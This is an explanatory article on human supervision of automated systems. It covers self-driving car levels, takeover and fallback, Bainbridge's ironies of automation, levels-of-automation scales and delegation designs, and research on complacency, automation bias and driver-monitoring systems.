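# Human supervision of automated systems and its removal: control, skill and responsibility

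## What it means to delegate to a machine and supervise it

In human supervision of automation, a machine carries out a task while a person watches it and corrects it or takes over when something goes wrong. Pilots supervise autopilots, control-room operators supervise chemical plants, and programmers supervise software agents that write code. As the machines improve, the people who run them tend to supervise them less, and in a few places they have stopped altogether. Whether that is wise depends on how well the machine performs alone and how much the supervisor was contributing, which can be less than the role implies.

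### One motorway, three arrangements

A car can now drive itself along a motorway under three arrangements, which differ in what the person inside must do. In all three, the car keeps its lane, holds its distance and brakes for traffic, so they look alike to other motorists.

In supervised operation the person must watch throughout and step in unprompted. Mercedes plans to sell a system of this kind in the United States from spring 2027. It will overtake, merge and take exits at up to 85 mph on approved roads, DeMattia reports in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*. Drivers can take their hands off the wheel but must keep paying attention. Under the United Nations' driver-assistance rules, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the driver always remains responsible and must constantly monitor both the road and the system. The car checks for hands on the wheel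 or eyes on the road, gives warnings, and finally stops if the driver ignores them. These checks detect only physical signs, so they can miss a driver who is facing the road but thinking about something else.

In on-call operation, the person need not watch but must take over when the system signals. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the rules for motorway systems that work at up to 130 km/h. The driver may watch a film on the car's display but must stay in the seat, belted and awake. The car checks for at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or head movement, within the last 30 seconds. When it meets something it cannot handle, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it issues a takeover request and switches off the film. The warning must intensify within four seconds. If the driver still does nothing, the car begins to stop, normally no sooner than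 ten seconds after the request began. A car holding 130 km/h covers about 360 metres in that time. Few manufacturers are this far along. *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Volkswagen is starting road tests in Hefei, with deliveries still a year off.

In unsupervised operation, nobody watches the car or is ready to take over in time to prevent a crash, and the person on board is a passenger. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, began offering its customers unsupervised freeway rides in November 2025, according to Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars* (2025). *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that California barred the cars from freeways on 11 November 2026 after they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. Waymo then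 suspended freeway rides in every city that had them and continued testing with trained specialists behind the wheel, a return to supervised operation.

Vehicle engineers number these arrangements as levels 2, 3 and 4 (or 5, if the car can drive on every road). The standard that defines the levels, ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), assigns each role according to the system's design, regardless of how people behave. A driver who stops looking at the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver, so an arrangement can count as supervised even when nobody is supervising it.

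### Takeover, fallback and safe stop

A takeover is the return of control from the machine to a person. In a car, the driver can start one by steering or braking, or the car can start one by issuing a takeover request.

The fallback is the person or system that must make the situation safe when the automation can no longer continue. A machine's ability to drive is separate from its ability to cope with its own breakdown. Connected Automated Driving's *Dynamic driving task fallback*, a glossary entry based on the same standard, gives the example of the on-call car, which can do all the driving within its approved conditions but still needs a person when a part fails. In supervised operation the driver is the fallback. In on-call operation the driver is still the fallback, with the car's own emergency stop in reserve. An unsupervised car has to be its own fallback. According to Connected Automated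 Driving's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), the on-call driver must not only answer the car's requests but also respond to an evident failure in the vehicle when no request comes.

Such a car falls back to a safe stop, the state a system reaches by itself when it cannot go on. Vehicle standards call this a minimal risk condition, a term that the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) has criticised as ambiguous. The ambiguity shows in the United Nations motorway rules, which require the car to seek the least risky place it can reach. That may be the hard shoulder, but it may also be the slowest lane or the lane the car is already in. A car standing in a live motorway lane has therefore made a safe stop under the rules, even though it is hardly safe in the ordinary sense. In some jobs even this is impossible. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-flight, so whoever removes the pilot must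 supply a machine that can keep flying despite its own faults.

All of this holds only inside an operating domain, the stated conditions of place, weather and task for which the automation is approved. The on-call motorway systems may run only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. A domain can be narrower still, as with the ISO/SAE International standard's example of a traffic-jam system that drives on a crowded freeway and needs a human driver again once the traffic clears. California's order against Waymo removed freeways from the company's domain and left city streets in it, so the same car with the same software may drive unsupervised on a city street but not on a freeway.

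### Sheridan's five tasks

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the standard description of the supervisor's work. In what he called supervisory control, the machine handles the moment-to-moment adjustments and the person directs the machine. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, lists his five tasks in their usual order. The supervisor plans before switching the automation on, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes to adjust or correct it, and learns from the result to plan better next time. Sheridan's short undated essay *Automation* lists a sixth task, diagnosis, between monitoring and intervening. Diagnosis matters for takeovers because a person who returns to the controls has to work out what is wrong before doing anything useful about it.

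Applied to the motorway, the five tasks fall out like this:

| Task | Supervised | On-call | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Driver picks the route and judges whether conditions suit the system | Same | Passenger picks the destination; company decides where and when cars run |
| Instructing | Driver switches the system on and sets it up | Same | Company puts the car into service |
| Monitoring | Driver, all the time | System; driver stays available | System |
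| Intervening | Driver, unprompted | Driver, on request | System; people may advise |
| Learning | Driver and manufacturer | Same | Company and regulator |

The person first loses the task of continuous monitoring, then that of intervening. The other three tasks remain, but they pass from the driver to an organisation and matter more. Chen and colleagues note that the need to monitor and intervene depends on how well someone planned and instructed beforehand. Once nobody can intervene, a planning mistake cannot be corrected during the trip. The Waymo cars had no driver aboard to steer them away from the roadworks. A regulator and the company responded afterwards by changing where the cars may go.

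Unsupervised operation still involves many people. They check that each car is fit for service, send it out, and deal with the police after a collision. Others respond when a car meets a scene its software cannot interpret. In remote assistance, a distant person advises the car, which keeps control, while in remote driving that person controls the vehicle directly. The 2021 revision of the American standard introduced these as two distinct functions (Assembly, *SAE revises levels of vehicle automation*). Waymo uses only remote assistance, which it likens to phoning a friend. The car sends a question, continues to act on its own sensors while it waits, and may reject the answer (Waymo, 2024). According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for roughly every 43 cars, which is too few to watch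 them all.

That description comes from the company, and an empty driving seat does not prove it. A car is supervised if preventing harm depends on the distant person acting in time. If it would hit something unless an assistant replied within two seconds, the assistant would be its supervisor, though badly placed to do the job. The operation is unsupervised in the proper sense if a late or mistaken reply causes no more than a delay.

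Sheridan wrote in the same essay that automation "has not replaced people and never will". Robotaxis partly support this claim, since people still plan, instruct and learn. But he also expected the human to remain the supervisor, and on the road it has turned out that people can give up that role while keeping the others.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Doubt about how much a supervisor can contribute predates all of these cars. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper researchers still cite, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, argued that automating a plant can increase the problems with its human operator. The paper is mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

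She begins with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and inefficient and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever "the designer cannot think how to automate", which amounts to watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, not chosen to suit a human being, and the operator may get little support in doing them.

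Taking over from an automated system requires skill. When moving a process to a new level, an experienced operator makes few adjustments and the process settles smoothly, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the process swings around its target. Physical skills deteriorate without practice, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. Knowledge also fades with disuse, because people recall what they use often and come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which the next generation would never acquire. The task has also become harder, because operators take over when something is already wrong. They must then take unusual actions, for which they should be more skilled than average and have a lighter workload.

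The operator also needs a current picture of the plant. Manual operators, she observed, came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must act at once has little information to go on. An on-call driver may get ten seconds, which seems short by comparison, even though a motorway is simpler than a refinery.

Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention on a nearly unchanging source for more than about half an hour. Operators therefore need alarms to alert them to problems, but someone must still notice when the alarms fail. Managers had tried making operators write down readings, but found that people can copy numbers without taking them in. More fundamentally, Bainbridge concludes that "the human monitor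 has been given an impossible task," because the company installed the computer to make decisions faster and better than the operator, using more information. The operator therefore cannot check its decisions as they happen, and can only judge whether they seem acceptable, using the same judgement that the company thought inadequate.

Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person, may need the most spending on training, because the work itself no longer provides practice.

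This is more an argument than a body of evidence. Bainbridge drew on experiments about attention and on comparisons of novices with experts, but she did not measure how much skill operators had lost, or how quickly. The half-hour limit also does not transfer directly to drivers, who have more to look at than a row of steady dials. Later writers have nonetheless found that her reasoning still holds. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields that depend heavily on technology and found that the technology was faster and more reliable than in 1983, but that the ironies remained. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend the idea to the usual remedies of training, procedures and design, which they argue can also make a problem worse. Regulators have accepted the premise as well. The introduction to the United Nations rules on driver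 assistance warns that the better a system is, the more drivers trust it and the less they supervise it.

Bainbridge's argument does not settle whether to keep the supervisor, and both defenders and critics of human supervision can fairly quote her. The problem she describes arises wherever a person remains the fallback. One solution is to keep that person capable. She suggests a spell of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. The alternative is to stop depending on the person. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she would have the plant shut itself down. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response at whatever cost, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Moving the person to a remote desk does not solve the problem, since Waymo's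 remote assistants see only the scenes the car could not handle.

### Why the boundary moves

Reliability is the most obvious reason for withdrawing supervision. Waymo reports that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, and estimates in its own analysis that they spared at least 841 people an injury. Labour cost is another reason, since a supervisor for every machine saves little labour. The army that commissioned the review by Chen and colleagues wanted one soldier to oversee several vehicles. Some tasks also happen too fast for a person to supervise, whatever the labour cost, as in some cyber defence and in the US Air Force system that takes control of a fighter about to hit the ground (National Academies, *Human-AI Teaming*, 2022). The same volume includes the "automation conundrum" of the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, a modern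 form of Bainbridge's point. It holds that the more reliable the automation, the less likely its overseers are to know what is happening and to be able to take over. Each improvement in the machine therefore makes its supervisor less useful, which can strengthen the case for removing that person even before the machine is good enough to work alone. The law is changing too, with a UN forum approving the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Under the notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, the rules count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the member countries object.

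## Deciding what the machine does and what the person keeps

In 1983, Bainbridge criticised designers for leaving the operator whatever they could not automate. In *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US nuclear regulator, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) write that designers at their worst still do this. They add that designers who do consider the person often use a "Fitts list", a comparison dating from 1951 of what people and machines each do well. Such a list can help decide who should do a single task, but it doesn't show what the person's day will be like once the machine has taken the tasks it does better.

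### Four functions and ten steps

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, observed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. They proposed that designers break each task into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting) and decide separately how far to automate each one. A navigation app, for example, gathers and analyses traffic data almost unaided, offers a few routes, and leaves the steering to the driver.

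For choosing and acting, designers usually measure the degree of automation on a ten-step scale. It goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. In its common modern form the steps are:

1. The person does everything.
2. The computer lists the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It recommends one.
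5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It carries out its recommendation unless the person vetoes it within a set time.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it.
10. It acts and ignores the person.

The largest change comes between steps 5 and 6. If the supervisor isn't paying attention, the machine waits at step 5 but proceeds at step 6. Designers can blur this distinction without noticing. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) sets out a control scheme for uncrewed naval boats with a mode called "human-approved execution" for safety-critical actions. In that mode the boat acts once an officer approves or a visible countdown runs out, so an officer who never looked at the screen would count as having approved.

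The scale suits gathering and analysing information less well, because those functions produce no action to approve. Automation of these functions ranges from showing raw readings, through highlighting the important ones, to hiding whatever the software classes as irrelevant. Heavy filtering can undermine a later requirement that a person approve every action, because someone who sees only what the software selected has little basis for refusing.

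After proposing a degree of automation for each function, the designer asks how it would affect the person's workload, awareness, vigilance and skill, and revises it if the effects are bad. The designer then considers how reliable the machine is and how serious the consequences of its mistakes would be. For air traffic control, Parasuraman and colleagues accepted a high degree of automation in gathering and analysing information, if the equipment proved reliable. For choosing what to do, they would stop at step 4 except in low-risk situations, so that the controller still has to make the decision.

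Later experiments broadly support automating the early functions first. The National Academies' review of them concludes that software that helps people understand a situation is the least likely to leave them out of the loop, and software that performs a whole function from data to action is the most likely. It also reports what Onnasch and colleagues called the lumberjack effect, in which more automation improves results while it works and makes them worse when it fails. Intermediate degrees of automation leave people better informed than full automation, but generally not well enough to remove the problem, so a designer who chooses one still has to make sure the supervisor can cope.

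A single degree of automation is rarely right for a whole task either. Van Tuijn and colleagues showed two naval experts one interface in which the boat proposes tasks and another in which it pursues goals by itself, and neither was better in every situation. They then built a combined design in which the boats gather and interpret information largely on their own, the officer chooses among ranked actions, and the boats carry out only routine manoeuvres without asking. Two other experts preferred the combined design. Only four experts took part, so the evidence is limited, and the designers note that officers may lose track of which mode they are in.

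### The driving levels and the fallback

The driving levels in the ISO/SAE standard sort systems mainly by the role that remains for the person, rather than by the machine's ability. The standard leaves out hazard warnings, for instance, because a warning neither does any of the driving nor changes the driver's role in it. Most of the levels differ in who acts as the fallback.

The level of driving automation determines who takes over when the automation cannot continue. Up to level 2 this is the driver, who is already driving. A level 1 car either steers or controls its speed, and a level 2 car does both. At level 3, a person who has stopped driving must start again when prompted. From level 4, the car handles the problem itself. SAE International's *SAE Update* (2021) calls systems up to level 2 "driver support" and those above it "automated driving".

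On an uneventful motorway, a level 3 car behaves much like a level 2 car, but the person's job is very different. The level 2 driver scans the traffic all the time, and so should already know where the other cars are when something goes wrong. The level 3 driver may be watching a film, and has the new and difficult task of putting it aside, understanding an unfamiliar scene and driving through whatever the car could not handle.

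At level 4, the car's own emergency stop, which was a backup at level 3, becomes the main plan, so the person can now sleep, sit in the back or be unable to drive.

Each higher level of automation still requires substantial engineering. A level 3 car must detect hazards that a level 2 car can leave to its driver, and a level 4 car must cope when its own parts fail. But little of this work is visible on an ordinary journey, whereas the person's duties change as soon as the level does.

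The ten-step scale would capture none of this. A car that brakes by itself and then reports it on the dashboard is at step 7 whether the person is watching the road, watching a film or asleep. A designer needs to decide both how much say the person has in the machine's choices, which the scale measures, and what happens when the machine can no longer handle the situation, which the driving levels describe.

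### Delegating with plays

Scales of this sort suggest that the designer fixes the division in advance, but the supervisor can instead set it task by task, as a manager does with staff. *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) describes a version of this approach based on a sports team's playbook. The person and the machine share a model of the work that breaks tasks into smaller tasks. The person calls a named "play", which stands for a goal and a range of acceptable ways to reach it, and then specifies as much detail as seems wise.

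Miller's *Delegation Architectures* distinguishes five ways to give such an instruction. The supervisor can state a goal, specify a plan, forbid something, require something, or set priorities for the machine to apply when it has to choose. In each case the machine must comply or report that it can't.

His prototype planned missions for uncrewed combat aircraft. The planner picks a play such as "airfield denial" (putting an enemy airfield out of use) and marks a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous on a map. The software is programmed with the stages of such a mission, which are flying in, attacking and flying out, so it can complete the plan from those five selections. A planner who wants more control can open the flying-in stage, specify formation or altitude, and leave the rest to the software. If the target is beyond the aircraft's fuel range, the software reports that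 no workable plan exists.

This version did its planning before take-off. Revising a play midway is harder because the software has to keep track of what has already happened. For example, if an aircraft is already circling when the new order arrives, the revised play should leave out the take-off.

Supervisors also leave much of what they want unsaid. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, points out that an American football captain doesn't have to tell the team not to shoot its opponents, although shooting them might help the play succeed. Human subordinates already know such rules, but engineers have to build them into a machine. Miller suggests flagging any play that would run an aircraft's fuel down to its reserve and warning the supervising pilot before the play starts. This works only for dangers the engineers foresaw, so a supervisor who delegates needs to know which unstated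 rules have been built into the machine.

NASA researchers adopted plays while studying whether airliners could fly with one pilot and support from the ground. *Human-Automation Teaming*, by Battiste, Lachter and colleagues, describes a tool that recommended airports for an aircraft in trouble. Users liked an early version but could not always tell whether its recommendations favoured weather, distance or time, and one reported relying on personal judgement instead. The team responded with three principles taken from how airlines train crews to work together: the software shows its reasons, the person and the software can discuss the options, and only the person carries out the final action.

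The revised ground station offered 13 plays for situations such as a system failure. When the operator called a play, a checklist appeared with the person's tasks in white and the machine's in blue. The play also set the weight that the software gave to each factor, such as arrival time or services at the airport. The operator could change a weight with a slider and immediately see how the recommendations changed. Setting priorities like this is Miller's fifth way of delegating. Twelve airline pilots who used a cockpit version in a simulator reported that it made diversion decisions easier and reduced their work.

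Most of the evidence for plays is about workload. The National Academies review cites studies in which plays reduced workload even when none of them fitted the situation well. But an operator with a lighter workload may still miss a bad recommendation. Someone who can start a complicated mission by making five selections may not have thought about the rest of the plan. The same review lists the effect of plays on awareness as an open question.

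### Letting the system change the division

In adaptive automation, the system changes the division of work between person and machine during the work. O'Hara and Higgins define it as a real-time change in the degree of automation, triggered by conditions such as poor performance or a high workload. The trigger can also be a timetable, a critical event or a bodily signal of strain. For example, a US Air Force system takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground, when there is no time to consult the pilot.

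With this approach, a system can take tasks away from a person who has too much to do, or give some back to a person whose attention has lapsed because they have too little to do. Choosing between these is difficult because an operator's performance can drop for either reason. If the system misclassified overload as boredom, it would add work for someone who already had too much.

O'Hara and Higgins found that adaptive automation generally improved both task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. A smaller body of research suggested that it also helped operators recognise failures and recover from them. It worked better when the system followed the etiquette of a human crew, for example in how it interrupted people. In a study by Kaber and Endsley, described by the National Academies, the degree of automation mainly affected how well people understood the situation, while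 the share of time under automation mainly affected their workload. These findings suggest that designers should consider timing and degree together.

Delegation leaves this choice to the person, an arrangement researchers call adaptable automation. People can prepare for a change they make themselves. In a 2021 review that the National Academies cite, Calhoun found that the few studies comparing it with adaptive automation, in which the system makes the change, generally favoured the adaptable kind for workload, performance and preference. But people may be too busy to change the setting when they most need to. A sensible mixture would let the person decide in ordinary conditions and allow automatic changes only in emergencies that leave no time to decide, under rules the person knows beforehand.

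### What levels leave out

Some researchers think the whole vocabulary of levels is a mistake. The National Academies list Bradshaw and colleagues (2013) among the critics who say that levels are unscientific, of little use, and treat people and machines as interchangeable. In their view, a level records who has the task, but success often depends on how the person and the machine affect each other. Matthew Johnson, Bradshaw and others had already centred robot design on this interdependence in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011), calling their approach coactive design. They published a fuller method under that name in 2014.

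The method starts with a table of subtasks. For each one, the designer asks whether the machine can do all of it reliably, all of it with occasional errors, only part of it, or none of it. The designer then asks the same about the person, and whether the one not doing the subtask could help. Some help is essential, while other help only makes the work faster or more reliable. Finally, to make that help possible, the designer works out what each party must be able to see and predict about the other, and how one can redirect the other.

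A car approaching roadworks, where temporary lane markings cross the old ones, can usually follow the lane but may choose the wrong markings. The driver can steer through unaided or correct the car as it steers. To correct it in time, the driver needs to see which markings the car is following, know that it may hold to the old line where they cross, and be able to overrule it with a light turn of the wheel. These needs give the designer three features to build, whereas classifying the car as "Level 2" would have established only that the driver is responsible.

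Kaber and Endsley have defended levels of automation, and the National Academies summarise their case. Levels give a definite meaning to vague words like "semi-autonomous", they can change during the work, and they describe decisions that designers have to make anyway. They also let researchers vary automation systematically and measure its effect on people. Most of this is persuasive, and it answers the complaint that levels are necessarily fixed. The claim about measurement is less secure outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning, two human-factors researchers, note in a reply to Kaber that he sees a frustrating gap between what such models predict and what operators of complex systems do. They agree with him that the field should move from artificial experiments to the problems of real workplaces.

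A regulator or a court needs a short statement of who must do what, which a level provides, while an engineer designing the dashboard needs the longer table.

### The motorway, duty by duty

A table of duties can also show work that nobody has been given. The table below sets out the duties of motorway driving under the three arrangements. The last column assumes that the company removes the driver and gives no other person the driver's duties. The word **Nobody** marks a duty that lapses as a result.

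| Duty | Supervised | On-call | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check tyres, load and sensors before setting off | Driver | Driver | **Nobody** |
| Keep the lane and distance, brake for traffic | System | System | System |
| Catch a hazard that the system has missed | Driver | **Nobody** | **Nobody** |
| Recognise that the car is leaving its operating domain | Driver | System | System |
| Respond to an evident fault that sets off no alert | Driver | Driver | **Nobody** |
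| Make the situation safe when the automation cannot continue | Driver | Driver on request, with the car's own stop in reserve | System |
| Get people out of a car stopped in a dangerous place | Driver | Driver | **Nobody** |
| Help the injured and deal with police after a crash | Driver | Driver | **Nobody** |

The most serious gap appears while a person is still in the driving seat, because an on-call driver protects only against failures the car can detect. If the car does not recognise that it is in difficulty, it issues no takeover request, and the driver is entitled to be watching a film. The row on the operating domain has the same weakness. A car that does not recognise roadworks will carry on into them, and the duty to catch that mistake falls under the row above, where the on-call column reads "Nobody".

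Reassigning duties will not fill that gap while the person is free to look away. The maker can add a second, independent way of detecting hazards, which may catch some that the first one misses. Even then, at both level 3 and level 4, the system has to miss so few hazards that the company and the regulator can accept the result without a human check.

The gaps that appear only in the last column are easier to close, because most call for ordinary staff and equipment. A depot worker can inspect the tyres. Extra sensors can detect some faults that a driver would have felt through the seat. A passenger who notices another fault can press a stop button, although passengers have no duty to notice anything. Getting people away from a car in a live lane is harder because outside help takes time to arrive, so the company has to tell passengers what to do and choose stopping places with this delay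 in mind.

Like the driving levels, the supervised column shows only the driver's assigned role. It looks the safest of the three because it has no gaps, but in practice there is a gap when the driver stops paying attention.

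## Checking whether the supervisor notices errors

Inattention is hard to spot because a reviewer who glances at each case and approves it leaves the same records as a careful one. An organisation that relies on supervisors needs to know what share of the machine's errors they would catch. Waiting for accidents to find out allows harm to occur, and it is slow because a good machine rarely makes mistakes.

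### Why people miss errors

Researchers distinguish three reasons why supervisors miss errors. For example, a hospital worker might check X-rays that software has already sorted into normal and suspect. The worker's vigilance, the ability to stay alert for something rare, declines during a shift, so the worker may eventually stare at an image without taking it in, despite trying hard. Complacency is checking an automated system less than its real error rate warrants. If the software has been right for months, a complacent worker hurries through the images marked normal and spends the time on something else. Deference, which researchers call automation bias, occurs when the worker looks properly and sees a shadow, but lets the matter drop because the software marked the image normal.

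Fatigue and deference to the software also have different remedies. A break may restore vigilance, but a rested worker can still defer. Workers who must record their own judgment before seeing the software's cannot defer to it on the first reading, though they may still be tired.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported the classic experiments on complacency in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions for some people, either high or low, while for others its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people with the constant routine were substantially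 worse at noticing its failures than those whose routine varied.

People missed failures when they had other tasks and the automation's reliability stayed constant. When monitoring was their only task, they noticed failures very efficiently, regardless of how the reliability varied. Falling vigilance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the misses, since it should have affected people who were only monitoring at least as much. Drivers on a motorway can face the same conditions as the people who missed failures, because the automation is steady and a phone is within reach. But the sessions lasted half an hour, so they cannot show how people behave after a year without a failure.

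Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on complacency and deference in 2010. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) summarises their review as showing that people with an imperfect decision aid miss problems it fails to flag and follow its advice when it is wrong. Experts do this too, and neither training nor instructions have prevented it, so telling supervisors to pay attention is a weak safeguard. However, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found in 2008 that people work differently with an aid if they have seen it fail during training.

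The degree of automation also matters. The evidence for the lumberjack effect comes from Onnasch and colleagues' 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the degrees of automation in each one and compared that ranking with people's performance. On this measure, 1 means that more automation always went with better performance, and −1 means that it always went with worse. The average was 0.51 while the automation worked, and −0.34 in the nine experiments that tested people after a breakdown, when they had to do the job by hand.

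The pattern was stronger in experiments where the automation chose the action as well as analysing information. The averages in those experiments were 0.68 and −0.90, although the second came from only two experiments. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, but the few studies with experts showed the same pattern. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in complex workplaces, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. Cars provide a test outside the laboratory, since many ordinary people now supervise them every day.

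### Drivers with partial automation

Much of the evidence on drivers comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. In one of its trials, volunteers drove a Volvo for four weeks with Pilot Assist, which steers and keeps its distance from the car ahead under the driver's supervision. By the end, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. Only ten people took part in that comparison.

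In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues extended the trial to three groups. All three were more distracted with the system than without it. Where inattention grew over the weeks, the likely cause is complacency rather than tiredness, which builds up over minutes or hours. But one group was highly distracted from the beginning, so those drivers may have trusted the system before they had used it.

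A wider review found milder effects. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 papers, with 1,482 participants, that compared partial automation with manual driving. Drivers looked away from the road more when the automation was on, by about half a standard deviation. This is a moderate effect, and it did not differ significantly between real roads and simulators. Drivers also did slightly more side tasks, such as texting, but most of that increase came from three simulator samples. In the seven on-road samples, the increase was small enough to be due to chance.

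Mental workload hardly differed between the two kinds of driving. Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers look around to relieve boredom, but this doesn't fit their result well, since a bored driver should find the task easier. Drivers may instead look away out of complacency, because they think it is safe.

Drivers can watch the road and still fail to intervene. In *Advanced driver assistance*, an IIHS overview, Mueller cites studies in which this happened to drivers who trusted the system too much, even though they could see the hazard ahead. This looks more like deference to the system than inattention, and a device that tracks where drivers look would not detect it.

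### What driver monitoring measures

An older way to check a driver's attention is a sensor that detects whether the driver is applying force to the steering wheel. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025) studied 14 people new to partial automation who drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, the car's Autopilot system relied entirely on such a sensor (IIHS, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*).

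The drivers covered more than 19,300 km with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every 5 km (Malay Mail, 2024). They responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel, which mostly kept the warnings from escalating. Mueller and Gershon's team found that drivers learned the sequence of warnings. A quick response therefore shows that the driver noticed the warning, but not that they looked at the traffic. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) reports similar evidence from interviews with 103 Tesla users. Users found the hands-on-wheel check easy to get around, and some knowingly broke the rules.

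A camera that tracks the driver's eyes or head is harder to fool with a nudge of the steering wheel. Ford's BlueCruise, which allows hands-free driving on approved roads, uses one. Even so, in 2024 two Ford Mustang Mach-Es with BlueCruise switched on hit stationary vehicles at highway speed, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia. CBT News reports that the crashes killed three people and that neither driver tried to brake. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, described both crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (March 2026).

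The investigators concluded that Ford's monitoring "did not effectively mitigate visual distraction and driver disengagement", according to Collision Repair Mag. They also criticised Ford for letting drivers switch off automatic emergency braking and set the cruising speed up to 20 mph above the limit. Ford replied that the investigation had found no defect or equipment failure in BlueCruise. The Philadelphia driver was drunk, speeding and probably using a phone, so automation was only part of the cause. The two crashes show that a driver can remain disengaged despite the camera, though they are too few to show how often it fails. The NTSB has called for better monitoring and federal performance standards.

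IIHS began rating these safeguards in 2024. Claims Journal's *Tesla, Rivals Get Low Marks for Automated-Driving Technology* (2024) reports that systems from Tesla, Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Ford, General Motors and several other makers received "poor" overall ratings, although each did well on some part of the test. The ratings cover how systems prevent misuse, such as by monitoring drivers and escalating warnings, but do not measure how many hazards drivers miss.

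Another approach is to give the driver something to do through cooperative steering, which allows small corrections within the lane without switching the automation off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey of owners of four makes of car. Those whose cars had this feature were 40–48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in tense situations. The survey recorded only what drivers said they would do, and people who prefer to stay involved may choose such cars.

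### What the crash figures show

Partial automation could still make driving safer if it prevented more crashes than inattentive drivers caused. IIHS compared crash rates for Nissan Rogues with different equipment. Rogues with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes than those with neither. The reduction was 54% for Rogues that also had adaptive cruise control, Edmunds reports, and 62% for those with ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation.

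The last step is probably due to some other difference in the cars or their owners, perhaps better headlights, rather than to supervised driving. IIHS found the same apparent benefit on low-speed roads, where drivers have little use for the system because below 37 mph its lane-centring works only when the car is following another vehicle. Lane-centring also seemed to add little in insurance data for BMW and Mini cars. A package with adaptive cruise control reduced claims for damage to other people's property by 25%, and a package that added lane-centring had nearly the same effect.

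Mueller reports that IIHS has still found no reduction in crashes beyond what the crash-avoidance features achieve. This could mean that partial automation makes little difference, or that its benefits and the harm from inattention roughly cancel out. Crash totals cannot show which explanation is right. They are also a poor measure of a system that people use mainly on motorways, where crashes are relatively infrequent. Mueller cites an IIHS estimate that even flawless automation on every interstate mile would reduce American road deaths by at most 17%. By contrast, automatic braking halves rear-end crashes without needing human supervision.

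### Supervisors who stay alert

Some people supervise well, as those with no competing task did in 1993. In one study that Vasta and Biondi reviewed, a sample of 120 drivers spent no more time looking away with partial automation than without it, although a sample of 30 drivers did. In a simulator study by He and colleagues, drivers using automation spent more time than manual drivers looking at clues to what the traffic would do next. Automation may therefore free attention that some drivers use well.

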